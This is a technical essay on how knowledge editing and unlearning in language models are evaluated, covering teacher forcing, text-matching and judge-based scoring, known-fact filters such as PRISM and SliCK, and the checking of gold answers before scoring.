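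GRACE loses most of its score as soon as the prompt changes, even though the instruction is little more than "Please answer the question". For the other four, the largest loss comes in the last row. In this sequence, cutting off the answer hid more failures than teacher forcing did, although teacher forcing has the worse reputation.

How much teacher forcing inflates a score depends on how many answers are partly right. If every token of the target passes under teacher forcing, a model that always takes its most probable token will write the target word for word, because the preceding text is the same at each step. The inflation comes from answers like "Lusaka" in the invented example, where the model gets the first token wrong and still gets credit for the rest. This would explain why dropping teacher forcing did not lower FT-M's score when the question appeared alone, where every token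 was already right, but lowered it by nearly 14 points when an instruction came first. It would also explain most of a gap in Pohl and colleagues' results on zsRE, where the unedited GPT-J scores 0.278 by top choice and 0.066 by text search.

An evaluator who has only teacher-forced results can therefore fix them by counting an answer as right if every token passes and wrong otherwise. This gives the same score as free generation cut to the target's length.

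Teacher forcing still doesn't measure anything the model would write before or after the target. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the evaluator corrects the input after every mistake, so errors never accumulate as they would in use. In a model that reasons before it answers, the untested reasoning can change the answer. *CRANE* (2026), a study of editing in models that reason about images, describes an edit about a building. Teacher forcing gave near-perfect accuracy, but when the same model generated freely, it identified the building as part of the Mexican university UNAM, explicitly rejected the edited fact, and answered from the picture.

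The last row of the table mixes different failures. Yang and colleagues give three examples of what their edited models wrote after reaching the target. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Another, asked who was the first lady nominated to the upper house of India's parliament, named Mary Kom and then continued writing about her boxing. A third wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". Only the last addition contradicts the answer. But the judge's instructions list a repeated answer as incorrect, so some of the drop reflects a failure to stop rather than a failure to give the requested fact. Yang and colleagues don't report how much. Models without conversational training often keep writing past the answer even before any edit, so an evaluator should check how often the unedited model repeats itself before attributing the repetition to the editing method.

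Some later papers have changed their tests accordingly. *EtCon* (2025) uses the same design, in which the model generates until a stop token and a judge assesses the answer. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* makes free generation a core measure. But *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes teacher forcing as widely adopted in editing evaluations and cites papers from 2025 and 2026 that use it, so a success rate in a recent paper may still be the share of tokens that match.

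### What text search misses and what it lets in

Text search is the simplest way to score the output a user would see. Pohl and colleagues checked it by hand on 200 examples, asking raters whether the first answer the model gave was correct. They chose 150 of these because at least one editing method produced a match only in the second half of a 64-token output, where they expected text search to make mistakes.

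For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", with the target "Rome", the model continued with his years in the Italian Parliament, which is close because the parliament sits in Rome. But the search found its match three sentences later, in a statement that De Gasperi was born in Rome. The model answered another question, about the main mineral in lithium batteries, with "Lithium". The search missed this because the target had a lowercase "l", and the answer passed only because "lithium salts" appeared further on. Ignoring capitalization would fix this case, but it can only add matches, and some of the new ones will be accidental.

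The accuracy of text search depends heavily on output length. With at least 10 generated tokens, it rarely missed a correct answer, but beyond about 30 tokens, accidental matches became more common. These matches affected some editors more than others. The context retriever gained on the in-context editor as outputs grew longer, and the hand ratings suggest that accidental matches caused the gain.

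Park and colleagues' strict rule also requires the old answer to be absent, to catch models that give the new answer and later revert to the old one. Some of their published examples show that this rule can fail answers that should pass. One edit changed the actor Jalil Lespert's mother tongue from French to Dutch. The model wrote that his mother tongue was Dutch and that he also had "a good understanding of French". This answer fails, although nothing in it contradicts the edit. Another edit changed a man's position from bishop to pope. The model called him pope and added that he was the bishop of Rome, as every pope is, so the answer fails because it contains the word "bishop".

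### Instructions for a judge

A judge model can recognise an unlisted alias and ignore a match that is irrelevant to the question. But it needs instructions, and researchers have written conflicting ones.

In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, a study of recovering original answers from edited models, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) publish an unusually detailed set of matching rules. They used the rules to measure how many facts unedited models recall. A judge should accept "the Boeing Company" for "Boeing", but reject "It's not jazz" when the target is jazz. The judge should also reject a text about a theologian's language if "German" appears only in "the German foreign minister". A text search would accept both of these wrong answers because they contain the target word.

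The choice of rule changed the scores considerably. For the unedited Llama 3, the judge marked 52.8% of answers correct, while a strict rule, which required the text to begin with the listed answer, marked 29.1% correct. For GPT-J the figures were 33.0% and 19.5%. The strict rule certainly misses some right answers, because it rejects any that begin with another word. The judge may also accept some wrong answers. Only human ratings of the same answers could show how much of the gap comes from each error.

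One conflict is over how to score repetition. Baser and colleagues tell the judge that repetition alone does not make a correct answer wrong, whereas Yang and colleagues tell theirs to fail repetitive answers, so a model that writes the right name four times passes in the first study and fails in the second.

Judges also differ on answers that name more than one thing. Given the target "Malia and Sasha", Yang and colleagues' judge should fail "Malia, Sasha, and Susan". Baser and colleagues' judge should accept "a striker, but he's also a midfielder" when the target is "midfielder". This lenient rule makes sense for testing whether a model can recall a fact, because the answer contains it, but it works badly for testing an edit. If an edit had replaced "midfielder" with "striker", the same sentence would pass as both the new answer and the old one. The evaluator can catch this by running the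 judge twice, once with each answer as the target, and counting any output that passes both times as an incomplete edit.

Models that retract their first answer raise a similar problem. The judge in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) scores responses from 0 to 5, and one example of a 0 is a response that states the edited fact, then retracts it and gives an answer based on the model's original knowledge. Pohl and colleagues' raters considered only the first answer, so they could have passed the same text. Most users would act on the model's final answer, which is a reason to score the whole output. Cutting the output to the target's length would remove the retraction.

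A judge's own knowledge can also interfere with its grading. If an edit changes the capital of Namibia to Lusaka, the judge may mark "Lusaka" wrong even though it is the target answer. Baser and colleagues therefore instruct their judge not to fact-check the gold answer, and Pohl and colleagues told theirs to imagine a context in which the requested answer is correct. This is clearly right for edits, because the target is whatever answer the edit requested. It can cause errors when the gold answer is supposed to be true. If a dataset still gives a former head of state as the answer, a judge that follows the instruction will fail every model that names the current one, and the result will measure agreement with the dataset. The evaluator should keep the instruction and have people check the gold answers separately, starting with questions on which several strong models agree with each other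 but not with the dataset.

A weak judge can agree with human raters less often than text search does. On Pohl and colleagues' 200 examples, text search agreed with the human raters 88 to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct agreed 90 to 96% of the time, and Mistral-7B-Instruct only 63 to 76%. Both judges are old, and current ones should do better. The sample also contains many of the hardest cases and is too small to show with confidence whether Qwen is better than text search. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* adds that editing targets typically have fewer than five tokens, and argues that comparing a long response with such a short target biases a judge.

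### Checks to run on a matching rule

The unedited model should be tested with the same prompts, output length and matching rule as the edited one. If the requested answers are false and the questions concern only the edited facts, the unedited model should score close to zero. A much higher score means that the rule counts something else as a match, or that the average includes questions whose answers should stay the same, which need a separate score. If a likelihood comparison gives any result near 50%, the model's written answers should be checked.

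Scoring the same outputs by at least two rules helps show how much the choice of rule matters. It matters less if both rules rank the editing methods in the same order. If the rankings differ, the evaluator should publish both and read the answers on which the rules disagree, which are usually few enough to make this practical. When a rule searches the output for the expected answer, plotting the score against the number of generated tokens shows whether matches late in the output account for the result.

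Before using a judge on real output, the evaluator should check that it gives the right verdicts on a set of test answers whose verdicts were fixed in advance. The set should include an alias, a denial, a repeated answer, a retraction, a mention of the target in an unrelated context, and an answer that correctly repeats the requested answer even though it is false. The evaluator should also publish the judge's instructions and exact version, because changing either can change every model's scores.

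People should then label a random sample of real answers. Suppose the judge passes a share h of the answers that people call right and a share f of those they call wrong. If the true success rate is t, the judge will report

s = h × t + f × (1 − t), so that t = (s − f) ÷ (h − f).

If a judge accepts 95% of matching answers (h) and 10% of non-matching ones (f), a reported 60% corresponds to a true rate of about 59%, because the errors nearly cancel. A reported 12% corresponds to about 2%. Wrongly accepted answers therefore distort the score most when the true rate is low, as it should be for an unedited model asked for a false answer or for a model that has unlearned a fact. Comparing judges also requires a large enough labelled sample. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of 200 labelled answers, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or about 2 percentage points, so a one-point advantage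 over another judge is very weak evidence that it is better.

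## Testing what the model knew beforehand

Suppose a model correctly answers 40 of 100 questions about its forget set before unlearning, and only 20 of those same 40 afterwards. Unlearning has removed 20 right answers. Reporting that the model has forgotten 80 facts would be a mistake, because it couldn't answer the other 60 questions correctly before unlearning.

Editing needs the same check, because an edit's effect depends on what the model already knew. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, distinguish modification, which replaces a fact the model already has, from injection, which adds one it lacks. Editing a model to say that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami is a modification if the model previously said he played for Paris Saint-Germain, and an injection if it did not know where he played. Questions about side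 effects need the check too, because a model that never knew who Messi's mother was has not been damaged if it fails to name her after the edit.

Evaluators usually test what the model knew beforehand with a known-fact filter, which keeps a fact in the evaluation only if the unmodified model already gets it right. Some filters require one correct answer to one prompt, while others check for agreement across many rewordings or samples.

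### The filters of MQuAKE and RippleEdits

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an edited model can answer questions that combine a chain of two to four facts. One chain links the film *WALL-E* to its creator, Andrew Stanton, then to his employer, Pixar, and then to Pixar's headquarters in Emeryville. A model that can't recall where Stanton worked will fail the combined question regardless of the edit, so the researchers filtered the chains first.

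They wrote one question template for each type of relation, put eight worked examples before the question to show the format, and asked GPT-J about each fact in a chain separately. If it missed one, they dropped the whole chain. They also tested the unedited facts in the chain that an edit creates. In one example, an edit makes James Watt the creator of *WALL-E*, and the new chain runs through his employer, the University of Glasgow, so GPT-J had to know already where Watt worked.

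MQuAKE includes only chains in which the unedited GPT-J recalls every fact. Vicuna-7B, the other model that Zhong and colleagues edited, recalls every fact in only 62.4% of them. If its failures were independent, it would recall about 85% of the individual facts, but one missing fact is enough to break a chain. More than a third of Vicuna's chains therefore contain a fact that it failed to recall before any editing, although an edit may happen to overwrite that fact. Anyone who runs MQuAKE on a newer model has the same problem, because the chains were still selected for what GPT-J knew.

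For RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues ran the filter separately for each model. They kept a test question only if the model answered it correctly before the edit, and kept an edit only if the model gave the requested answer afterwards. The table shows the average share of test questions they kept. The edits fall into three groups: facts recently added to Wikidata, facts about randomly chosen subjects, and facts about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages.

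| Model | Recent facts | Random subjects | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 29% | 33% | 71% |
| GPT-J | 33% | 34% | 76% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45% | 46% | 86% |
| LLaMA 7B | 44% | 49% | 87% |
| GPT-3 | 55% | 74% | 94% |

These models are all old, but the pattern would be hard to avoid with any filter of this kind. GPT-2 XL and GPT-3 are scored on different sets of questions, and GPT-3's set includes many that were too obscure for GPT-2 XL. The filter also removes far more questions about random subjects than about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues limit the harm by reporting the three groups separately. A pooled average would have been weighted towards famous people and places, most heavily for the weakest models.

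Testing the consequences of only successful edits creates a different problem, because success is known only after the edit. An editing method that works only on easy cases will be tested only on those cases, and may look better than a method that also handles hard ones. To compare two methods fairly, an evaluator can score both on the edits that both completed, and report how many each completed.

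Both filters use fixed templates and a single right answer per question, so neither shows whether the model recalled the answer or inferred it from a clue in the prompt.

### PRISM and the birthplace of Astrid Lindgren

If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have learned where she was born, or only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use this example to argue that a right answer alone doesn't show that a model has recalled a fact. Their method, PRISM, uses three criteria to separate four scenarios. The examples in this table come from GPT-2 XL.

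| Scenario | Completes a fact? | Confident? | Free of heuristics? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | No | – | – | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guesswork | Yes | No | – | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" |
| Heuristics | Yes | Yes | No | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
| Exact recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

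The first criterion, *fact completion*, requires the prompt to state a subject and a relation, and the model to predict an answer of the right type. For example, if the prompt asks for a place, the model must predict a place rather than a word like "the".

The second is *confident prediction*. Saynova and colleagues put each subject into several rewordings of the same statement, such as "was born in" and "is originally from", and look at the model's three most probable next tokens for each one. A prediction counts as confident if it appears in the top three for at least five rewordings, and as a guess if it appears for only one. They leave predictions that appear for two, three or four rewordings out of both groups because they wanted clean examples of each scenario.

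They chose the threshold by inspecting examples and expect small changes to it to matter little. But it is much stricter for some relations than for others. They have only five rewordings for a place of birth, so the right birthplace must reach the top three on all of them. For a country of origin they have 16, and the right country needs to reach the top three on only five. The right answer can also be in the top three without being the one the model would give. In the earlier example, where a model assigns 41% probability to a wrong capital and 39% to the right one, the right capital would pass this test on every wording while the model kept naming the wrong one. An evaluator who borrows the threshold for an editing study should add a requirement about the top answer and set the required agreement as a share of the rewordings.

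The third criterion, *no dependence on heuristics*, uses three filters to look for shortcuts:

- *Lexical overlap* flags a prediction that repeats part of the subject's name, as when GPT-2 XL says that the invented Olre Hellspirit was originally from "Hell".
- *Name bias* flags a prediction that is also among the model's ten most probable continuations of "[name] is a common name in the following country:", or of the same prompt about a city.
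- *Prompt bias* replaces the subject with a word such as "he" or "it", and flags the prediction if it is still among the top ten.

To collect examples of heuristics, Saynova and colleagues used a name generator to invent people, towns, bands and companies, and kept the confident predictions that exactly one type of shortcut could explain. For exact recall, they used real facts and kept predictions that were confident and correct, that no filter flagged, and whose subject had a Wikipedia page that drew more than 1,000 views on average in 2019. For GPT-2 XL, this gave 8,352 prompts with heuristic predictions, covering 1,868 invented subjects, and 1,322 prompts with exact recall, covering 191 facts. For Llama 2 13B, the exact recall prompts covered 601 facts.

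In the study, GPT-2 XL put "Ukraine" in its top three for six rewordings of a prompt about the citizenship of Serok Nuvrome, an invented person. A filter that requires agreement across rewordings therefore removes random guesses but not systematic ones, because the name that triggers the guess is the same in every rewording.

### The 1,209 known facts of CounterFact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the CounterFact dataset and causal tracing, a method for finding which parts of a model matter for recalling a fact. Causal tracing adds noise to the model's representation of the subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores one internal state at a time to find which ones bring the answer back. Later studies of recall have often reused the 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, on the assumption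 that the model recalls them.

Saynova and colleagues checked these 1,209 facts and found that the model probably relied on heuristics for 510 of them. The prompt alone could explain 335 of those answers, the person's name alone could explain 155, and both could explain the other 20. The researchers also judged that the model was unlikely to have memorized 365 facts, because their subjects had page-view scores of 1,000 or less. The two groups share 172 facts, so 703 facts are in at least one group. Of the rest, about 478 (40% of all 1,209) have popular subjects, and 28 appear to have no page-view score.

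Even the 478 may include guesses, because Saynova and colleagues could not apply their confidence test to CounterFact, which has only one prompt per fact.

Some prompts reveal the answer. A model can probably complete "professionally plays the sport of ice" with "hockey" without knowing who the athlete is. In 22 cases, adding noise to the subject made the original answer more probable. A filter that checks only for the expected word will also accept sentences that deny the fact. Eight prompts contain the word "not", including "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", which counts as correct when the model continues with "medicine".

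Mixing exact recall with other kinds of prediction can lead to wrong conclusions about how a model works. When Saynova and colleagues repeated causal tracing on each PRISM scenario separately, only exact recall showed the pattern that Meng and colleagues had found, in which feed-forward layers in the middle of the network are decisive as the model processes the last token of the subject's name. A mixture of 1,000 predictions showed much the same pattern, though only 330 were exact recall. Someone looking only at the mixture would have attributed the pattern to all 1,000 predictions, including the 670 from scenarios that didn't show it when tested separately.

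A small classifier trained on the tracing results distinguished the four scenarios with 72 to 78% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. This is good evidence that the scenarios differ inside the model, but weaker evidence that they differ because of memory, since the heuristic examples also have invented subjects while the recall examples have famous ones.

The heuristics filters also make mistakes in both directions. They can only show that a model could have used a shortcut. A model may continue "Astrid Lindgren is a common name in the following country:" with "Sweden" because it knows Astrid Lindgren well, and the name-bias filter would then flag a fact the model remembers. The filters also miss shortcuts. GPT-2 XL made confident predictions about invented subjects in 1,771 cases where no filter found a bias, and it associated a "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy.

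### Page views as a proxy for memorisation

An evaluator without access to a model's training data cannot count how often a fact appeared in it. Saynova and colleagues use Wikipedia page views instead, citing a strong correlation between popularity and memorisation that Mallen and colleagues reported in 2023. The RippleEdits results are consistent with that correlation. GPT-2 XL could already answer 71% of the test questions for edits to popular subjects, whose pages averaged about 7,400 views a day, compared with 33% for random subjects, whose pages averaged 68.

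GPT-3, however, could answer 74% of the questions in the random group, a higher share than GPT-2 XL answered in the popular group. A cutoff that works for one model will therefore misclassify many facts for a larger one. PRISM applies the same cutoff of 1,000 to all three of its models. For today's far larger models, a low number of page views would be a much less reliable sign of whether they have memorised a fact.

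Page views are also counted for a whole subject, not for each fact about it. Millions of people may read about a famous author, yet the model may not know where her grandmother was born. Page views also measure readers' interest in one year, which may not match the amount of text about the subject.

In CounterFact, the heuristics filters flagged 172 of the 365 facts about less popular subjects (47%) and 338 of the 816 about more popular ones (41%). The difference would probably be much larger if page views separated remembered facts from unremembered ones and the filters separated shortcuts from memory. At least one of the two measures must be quite noisy for these facts. Page views are a reasonable way to divide a dataset into groups and report a score for each, but a poor way to decide whether a model knows a particular fact.

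### Grades between known and unknown

A yes-or-no filter treats a fact the model always gets right the same as one it gets right occasionally. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) instead sort facts into four categories, in a scheme they call SliCK. They ask each question with ten different prompts, each containing four randomly chosen examples of similar questions with their answers. For each prompt, they record one answer generated by always taking the most probable token and 16 answers sampled at random, for a total of 170 answers per fact.

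They applied SliCK to Google's PaLM 2-S, using questions made from Wikidata triples. They then fine-tuned the model on some of the facts and tested it on others. The last column shows the model's accuracy on the test facts in each category when the training facts had the dataset's natural mix of categories and training stopped at the best point.

| Category | Ten most probable answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of facts | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
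|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Not considered | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Not considered | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | At least one right | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 36% | 1.8% |

The categories predict later behaviour well. The model had to answer the test questions from what it already knew, and it got only 1.8% of the Unknown ones right, which suggests that it did not know most of those facts. When fewer than ten prompts were used to label the facts, the model later got more of the Unknown ones right, so a short test wrongly labels some facts as unknown.

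WeaklyKnown is the hardest category to interpret, because one right answer in 160 can easily be luck. When asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, the model answered "film director", "actor" and "musician" before it gave the right answer, "journalist". It may have been guessing common occupations. If a model with no information about him answers "journalist" 1% of the time, it has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰) of giving that answer at least once in 160 independent samples. A single right answer is much better evidence when there are thousands of possible answers, as with the name of a spouse.

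SliCK varies the examples in the prompt, but not the wording of the question. If a fact is labelled HighlyKnown, the model answered correctly when the examples changed, but it may still answer incorrectly when the question is reworded. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only one model, because just labelling their dataset took more than 15 million answers.

Later studies have adapted the categories, so the same name can refer to different tests. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses 20 prompt variations and labels 46.6% of its facts HighlyKnown and 32.4% MaybeKnown. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) drops WeaklyKnown and keeps three categories, for facts the model gets right always, sometimes or never. Before comparing the share of HighlyKnown facts in two papers, a reader needs to check how many prompts each paper used and how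 the model's answers were generated.

### Facts a model ranks correctly but seldom states

All these filters look at answers the model produces. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, ask instead whether the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. They take a set of plausible answers to a question, give each a score using information from the model, and form every possible pair of a right and a wrong answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is

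K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs).

K depends on how one scores the answers. An *external* score uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, such as the probability of generating the answer, or the probability of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An *internal* score may also use the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score gives a higher K than every external one.

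One of the paper's test questions is which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The paper's illustration lists two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. When the answers were ranked by the model's probability of generating them, the right answer came first in three of the eight pairs, so K was 0.375. Asking the model to verify each answer raised K to 0.625. An internal classifier ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, for a K of 1.

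The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, the model generated 1,000 random answers plus its most probable one, and a judge model marked them. The gold answer did not come up for 64% of the questions, so Gekhman and colleagues added it. For the internal score, they trained a linear classifier on separate questions to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was correct. On average, K was 40% higher, in relative terms, with the internal score than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

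For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the gold answer above every wrong answer, although the model never generated a right answer in 1,000 attempts. The share falls to 7.2% if the gold answer must also have a probability below 1%. Every filter described so far would classify these facts as unknown.

The classifier's results warrant some scepticism. Random scores would also sometimes rank the gold answer first, most often when the model produced few different wrong answers. The classifiers that Herrmann and Levinstein tested did badly on negated sentences. Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording per question, and a single marking error by the judge can change whether a ranking counts as perfect. But they trained the classifier on other facts and compared answers to the same question, so it could not succeed just by recognising easy questions. The result is good evidence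 that some facts leave traces in a model that don't show up in its answers.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and concludes that the strongest ones have stored nearly all of them but often fail to recall them. Letting a model reason before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that it had stored but could not state directly. A filter run with reasoning off will therefore reject many facts that the model can state with reasoning on. Evaluators should use the same reasoning setting for the filter and the test that follows.

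Hidden knowledge matters a good deal for unlearning. If a developer removes a fact from the forget set because the model never states it, the model may still contain the information and output it later under a different prompt. Hidden knowledge is often less important for an edit, because the claim concerns what the model will answer.

### How the filter changes the score

A filter that counts a fact as known after one right answer makes any later change to the model look more destructive than it was. Suppose a model knows 300 of 1,000 facts and answers questions about them correctly in 95% of wordings. It guesses at the other 700 and is right 10% of the time. A filter that uses one wording per fact admits 285 known facts and 70 lucky guesses, 355 in all. If the evaluator leaves the model unchanged and asks about those 355 again in another wording, the model gets about 278 right, or 78%.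 An unlearning method that had no effect would therefore seem to have removed 22% of the facts.

Requiring correct answers to two wordings leaves about 271 known facts and 7 guesses, and the unchanged model then scores 93% on a third wording. Requiring correct answers to five wordings removes nearly all the guesses, but it also rejects 68 of the 300 facts the model knows. These figures assume that guesses are independent across wordings, but guesses like "Ukraine" for Serok Nuvrome are not, so adding wordings will not remove them.

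The easiest correction is to test the unmodified model twice, with one set of wordings to choose the facts and a new set to measure the "before" score. In the example, that score would then be 78% instead of 100%, and the useless unlearning method would show no effect.

Strict filters keep only the facts the model holds most firmly, which may behave differently from the rest, and fresh wordings don't fix this. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, ordinary fine-tuning on new facts caused much more forgetting among MaybeKnown facts than among HighlyKnown ones. An evaluator who checked for side effects only on HighlyKnown facts would have missed most of the damage. For unlearning, the bias could run the other way. If firmly held facts are harder to remove, a strict filter would make a method look less effective than it is on the whole forget set.

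How strict the filter should be depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. For studying how a model recalls facts, it makes sense to accept a small dataset that contains few guesses, as PRISM does. For most edits, a reasonable filter keeps a fact if the model's top answer is correct on at least four of five rewordings, and then checks for shortcuts. If the forget set contains private phone numbers, one correct answer in many samples should be enough to keep an item in the test, because a single leak would be harmful and a model is very unlikely to guess a phone number by chance.

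### What to report about a filter

Papers should report the share of facts they excluded alongside the score. If 40% of a dataset passes the filter and an edited model is right on 90% of those facts, it has been shown to be right on 36% of the original dataset. Readers can easily miss this when the abstract gives only the 90%. Breaking down the excluded facts by relation and popularity shows which kinds of fact the score no longer covers. The excluded facts should stay in the published data because they need their own tests.

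A paper should describe its filter in enough detail for someone else to run it, giving the wordings, any examples in the prompt, the number of samples, whether the model reasoned first, the matching rule, and the number of right answers required. "We use only facts the model knows" is too vague because it could describe any filter in this section. Reporting the main result under both a looser and a stricter version of the filter also helps. If an editing method's lead disappears when the filter requires agreement across rewordings, the lead may have come from lucky guesses.

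When comparing models, an evaluator can report each model's score both on the facts that model knows and on the facts all the models know. The shared set gives every model the same questions, but the weakest model largely determines what is in it, so it will contain mostly easy facts. If two models rank differently on the two sets, the evaluator should report that the choice of facts affected the comparison.

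The evaluator can directly estimate how often guesses pass the filter by replacing each real name with an invented one of the same kind and keeping the original gold answer. For example, an invented Swedish-sounding name could replace Astrid Lindgren. If the real names pass 60% of the time and the invented ones 15%, up to a quarter of the facts that passed could have done so without the model knowing anything about the subject.

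## Facts the model gets wrong or never learned

A known-fact filter excludes every question that the unmodified model gets wrong. In the hypothetical forget set of 100 questions, the model got 40 right, so the filter leaves 60 untested. An editor would usually want to start with those 60, because people edit models mainly to correct wrong answers. They also matter for unlearning, because someone who asks a developer to delete facts can't tell which ones the model has learned.

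### Six reasons an answer misses the gold answer

It makes sense to check the gold answers before counting a mismatch as the model's error. In *Event-level Knowledge Editing*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write questions and answers about the likely consequences of events. When they checked 100 of them by hand, about 85% were accurate. Annotators then checked the whole test set twice, and the researchers dropped every item with a wrong or disputed answer. Without this step, a model that was always right would have scored about 85%, while one that shared GPT-3.5's mistakes could have scored more. An evaluator who finds a wrong gold answer should correct it, rescore every model and publish the change. Evaluators should check a random sample of the passes as well as the failures, because a model that makes the same mistake as the dataset passes.

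Some questions have several correct answers. If a question asks which country has diplomatic relations with Canada, a model could correctly name India or Greece, but a dataset that lists only one would cause the other to be marked wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, removed every question for which their source listed more than one answer, because they couldn't otherwise tell whether the model was wrong. This is safe, but it tends to remove questions about awards, children and employers. Accepting any answer on a list keeps those questions, as long as someone checks answers that aren't on it. Anyone editing such a fact should also specify whether the new answer replaces the others or joins them, because if it joins them, a model that still gives an old answer isn't wrong.

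An outdated answer is one that used to be true. The evaluator can detect it by recording the dates when each gold answer was correct and comparing the model's answer with the earlier ones. An outdated answer is wrong for a question about the present, but the evaluator should report it separately from other errors because it suggests that the model learned the fact and needs an update.

A refusal is neither right nor wrong, so the results should give three shares: right, wrong and declined. A refusal is also poor evidence that the model has no answer. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decline questions about 20 invented authors. Its written answers then contained only 2% of the wording of the correct ones, down from 98%, but the length-adjusted probability it gave the correct answers fell only from 0.99 to 0.67. The model also declined nearly every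 question about the authors it was supposed to remember. Before recording a refusal as missing knowledge, an evaluator should rephrase the question and check the probabilities if they are available.

The remaining answers are wrong, and the evaluator has to separate stable ones from guesses. The resampling and rewording tests for known facts also work here if the target is the model's own most frequent answer instead of the gold answer. A stable wrong answer doesn't have to come from a false sentence in the training text. GPT-2 XL answered "Ukraine" for the invented Serok Nuvrome based on the name alone. If the answer is an unstable guess, there is nothing for an edit to correct, so the evaluator should report the edit as an injection.

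The table applies this to the 60 failed questions, with invented counts.

| Finding | Questions | Accuracy | Test of editing | Test of unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer wrong, model right | 4 | Right | Leave out | Keep, with the corrected answer |
| Another correct answer | 6 | Right | Leave out, unless the edit adds an answer | Keep, with all the correct answers |
| Outdated answer | 8 | Wrong, listed separately | Update, and test the old answer with its dates | Keep if the old answer is sensitive |
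| Stable wrong answer | 17 | Wrong | Correct | Choose between correction and deletion |
| Unstable guess | 20 | Wrong | Report as an injection | Leave out, unless a sensitive answer ever appears |
| Refusal | 5 | Declined | Ask again first | Ask again first |

The model answers 50% of the questions correctly, up from 40%, and declines to answer 5%. Of the 45 answers that are still wrong, only 17 are settled errors.

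### HalluEditBench

Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench because the usual editing datasets never check whether the model was wrong to begin with. On three of these datasets, Llama 2 7B already scored between 37% and 61% before any edit. An editing method that did nothing would get the same scores. If b is the accuracy before editing and a the accuracy after it, the net share of wrong answers that a method repaired is

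(a − b) ÷ (1 − b).

FT-L, a form of fine-tuning that limits how much the parameters can change, looks much worse by this measure than by its accuracy after editing.

| Dataset | Before editing | After FT-L | Net share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData recent | 47.4% | 56.3% | 17% |
| zsRE | 37.5% | 53.8% | 26% |
| WikiBio | 61.4% | 66.7% | 14% |

To find questions that models answer wrongly, Huang and colleagues took 143,557 triples from Wikidata, covering 26 topics in areas such as art, business and health. They removed triples with more than one object, turned the rest into questions, and put them to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model got between 12,600 and 14,400 questions wrong. They sampled about 2,000 of these per model, so each model has its own test set, and tested seven editing methods in five ways. Of the seven, only in-context editing and GRACE leave the model's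 original parameters unchanged.

| Dimension | What the edited model should do | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Answer the question it had wrong | GRACE and in-context editing did best |
| Generalisation | Answer reworded, reversed, yes-or-no and multiple-choice versions | Only in-context editing helped much, and GRACE left models worse than before |
| Portability | Answer questions that build on the new fact in up to six steps | Most methods fell below the unedited model |
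| Locality | Keep its answers to other questions about the same subject | On Llama 3 and Mistral, every method except FT-M and in-context editing scored below 40% |
| Robustness | Keep the new answer through up to ten rounds of challenges from a user | All methods dropped sharply on Llama 2, while ROME and MEMIT held up on the other two models |

Every model starts at zero on efficacy, so that score is the share of errors a method fixed. FT-M, another form of fine-tuning, scored 100% or nearly 100% on the three older datasets, but only around 60% on HalluEditBench with Llama 2 and Mistral. Huang and colleagues conclude that the older assessments may be unreliable.

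That conclusion is probably right, but unchecked prior answers can't explain FT-M's result. A method that gets every question right has fixed all the ones the model had wrong. Either the new questions are harder to edit or the scoring is stricter. Stricter scoring is a likely cause. Huang and colleagues took their test of the older datasets from earlier editing work, which usually relied on teacher forcing, and success on zsRE more than halved under Yang and colleagues' stricter test. Partial credit may also explain some of the 37.5% that Llama 2 scored on zsRE before any edit. Checking the prior answer therefore matters a great deal for a weak method such as FT-L, but very little for one that already scores 100%.

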